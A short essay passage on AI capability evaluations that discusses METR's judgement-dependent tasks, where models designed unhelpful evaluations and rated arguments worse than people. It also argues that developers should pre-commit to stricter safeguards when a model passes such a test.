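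Some tests are not yet saturated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures are some evidence against full automation of AI research, which requires choosing good questions. But the grades depend on the opinions of a few experts, and a model can speed up research a great deal without designing a useful evaluation.

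A developer that relies on such a test should decide in advance what it will do when a model passes. The safest default is to apply the stricter safeguards at once and relax them only if new evidence shows that the model lacks the ability. If the developer instead waits for a replacement test, the model may be in use for months while nobody knows whether it is safe.
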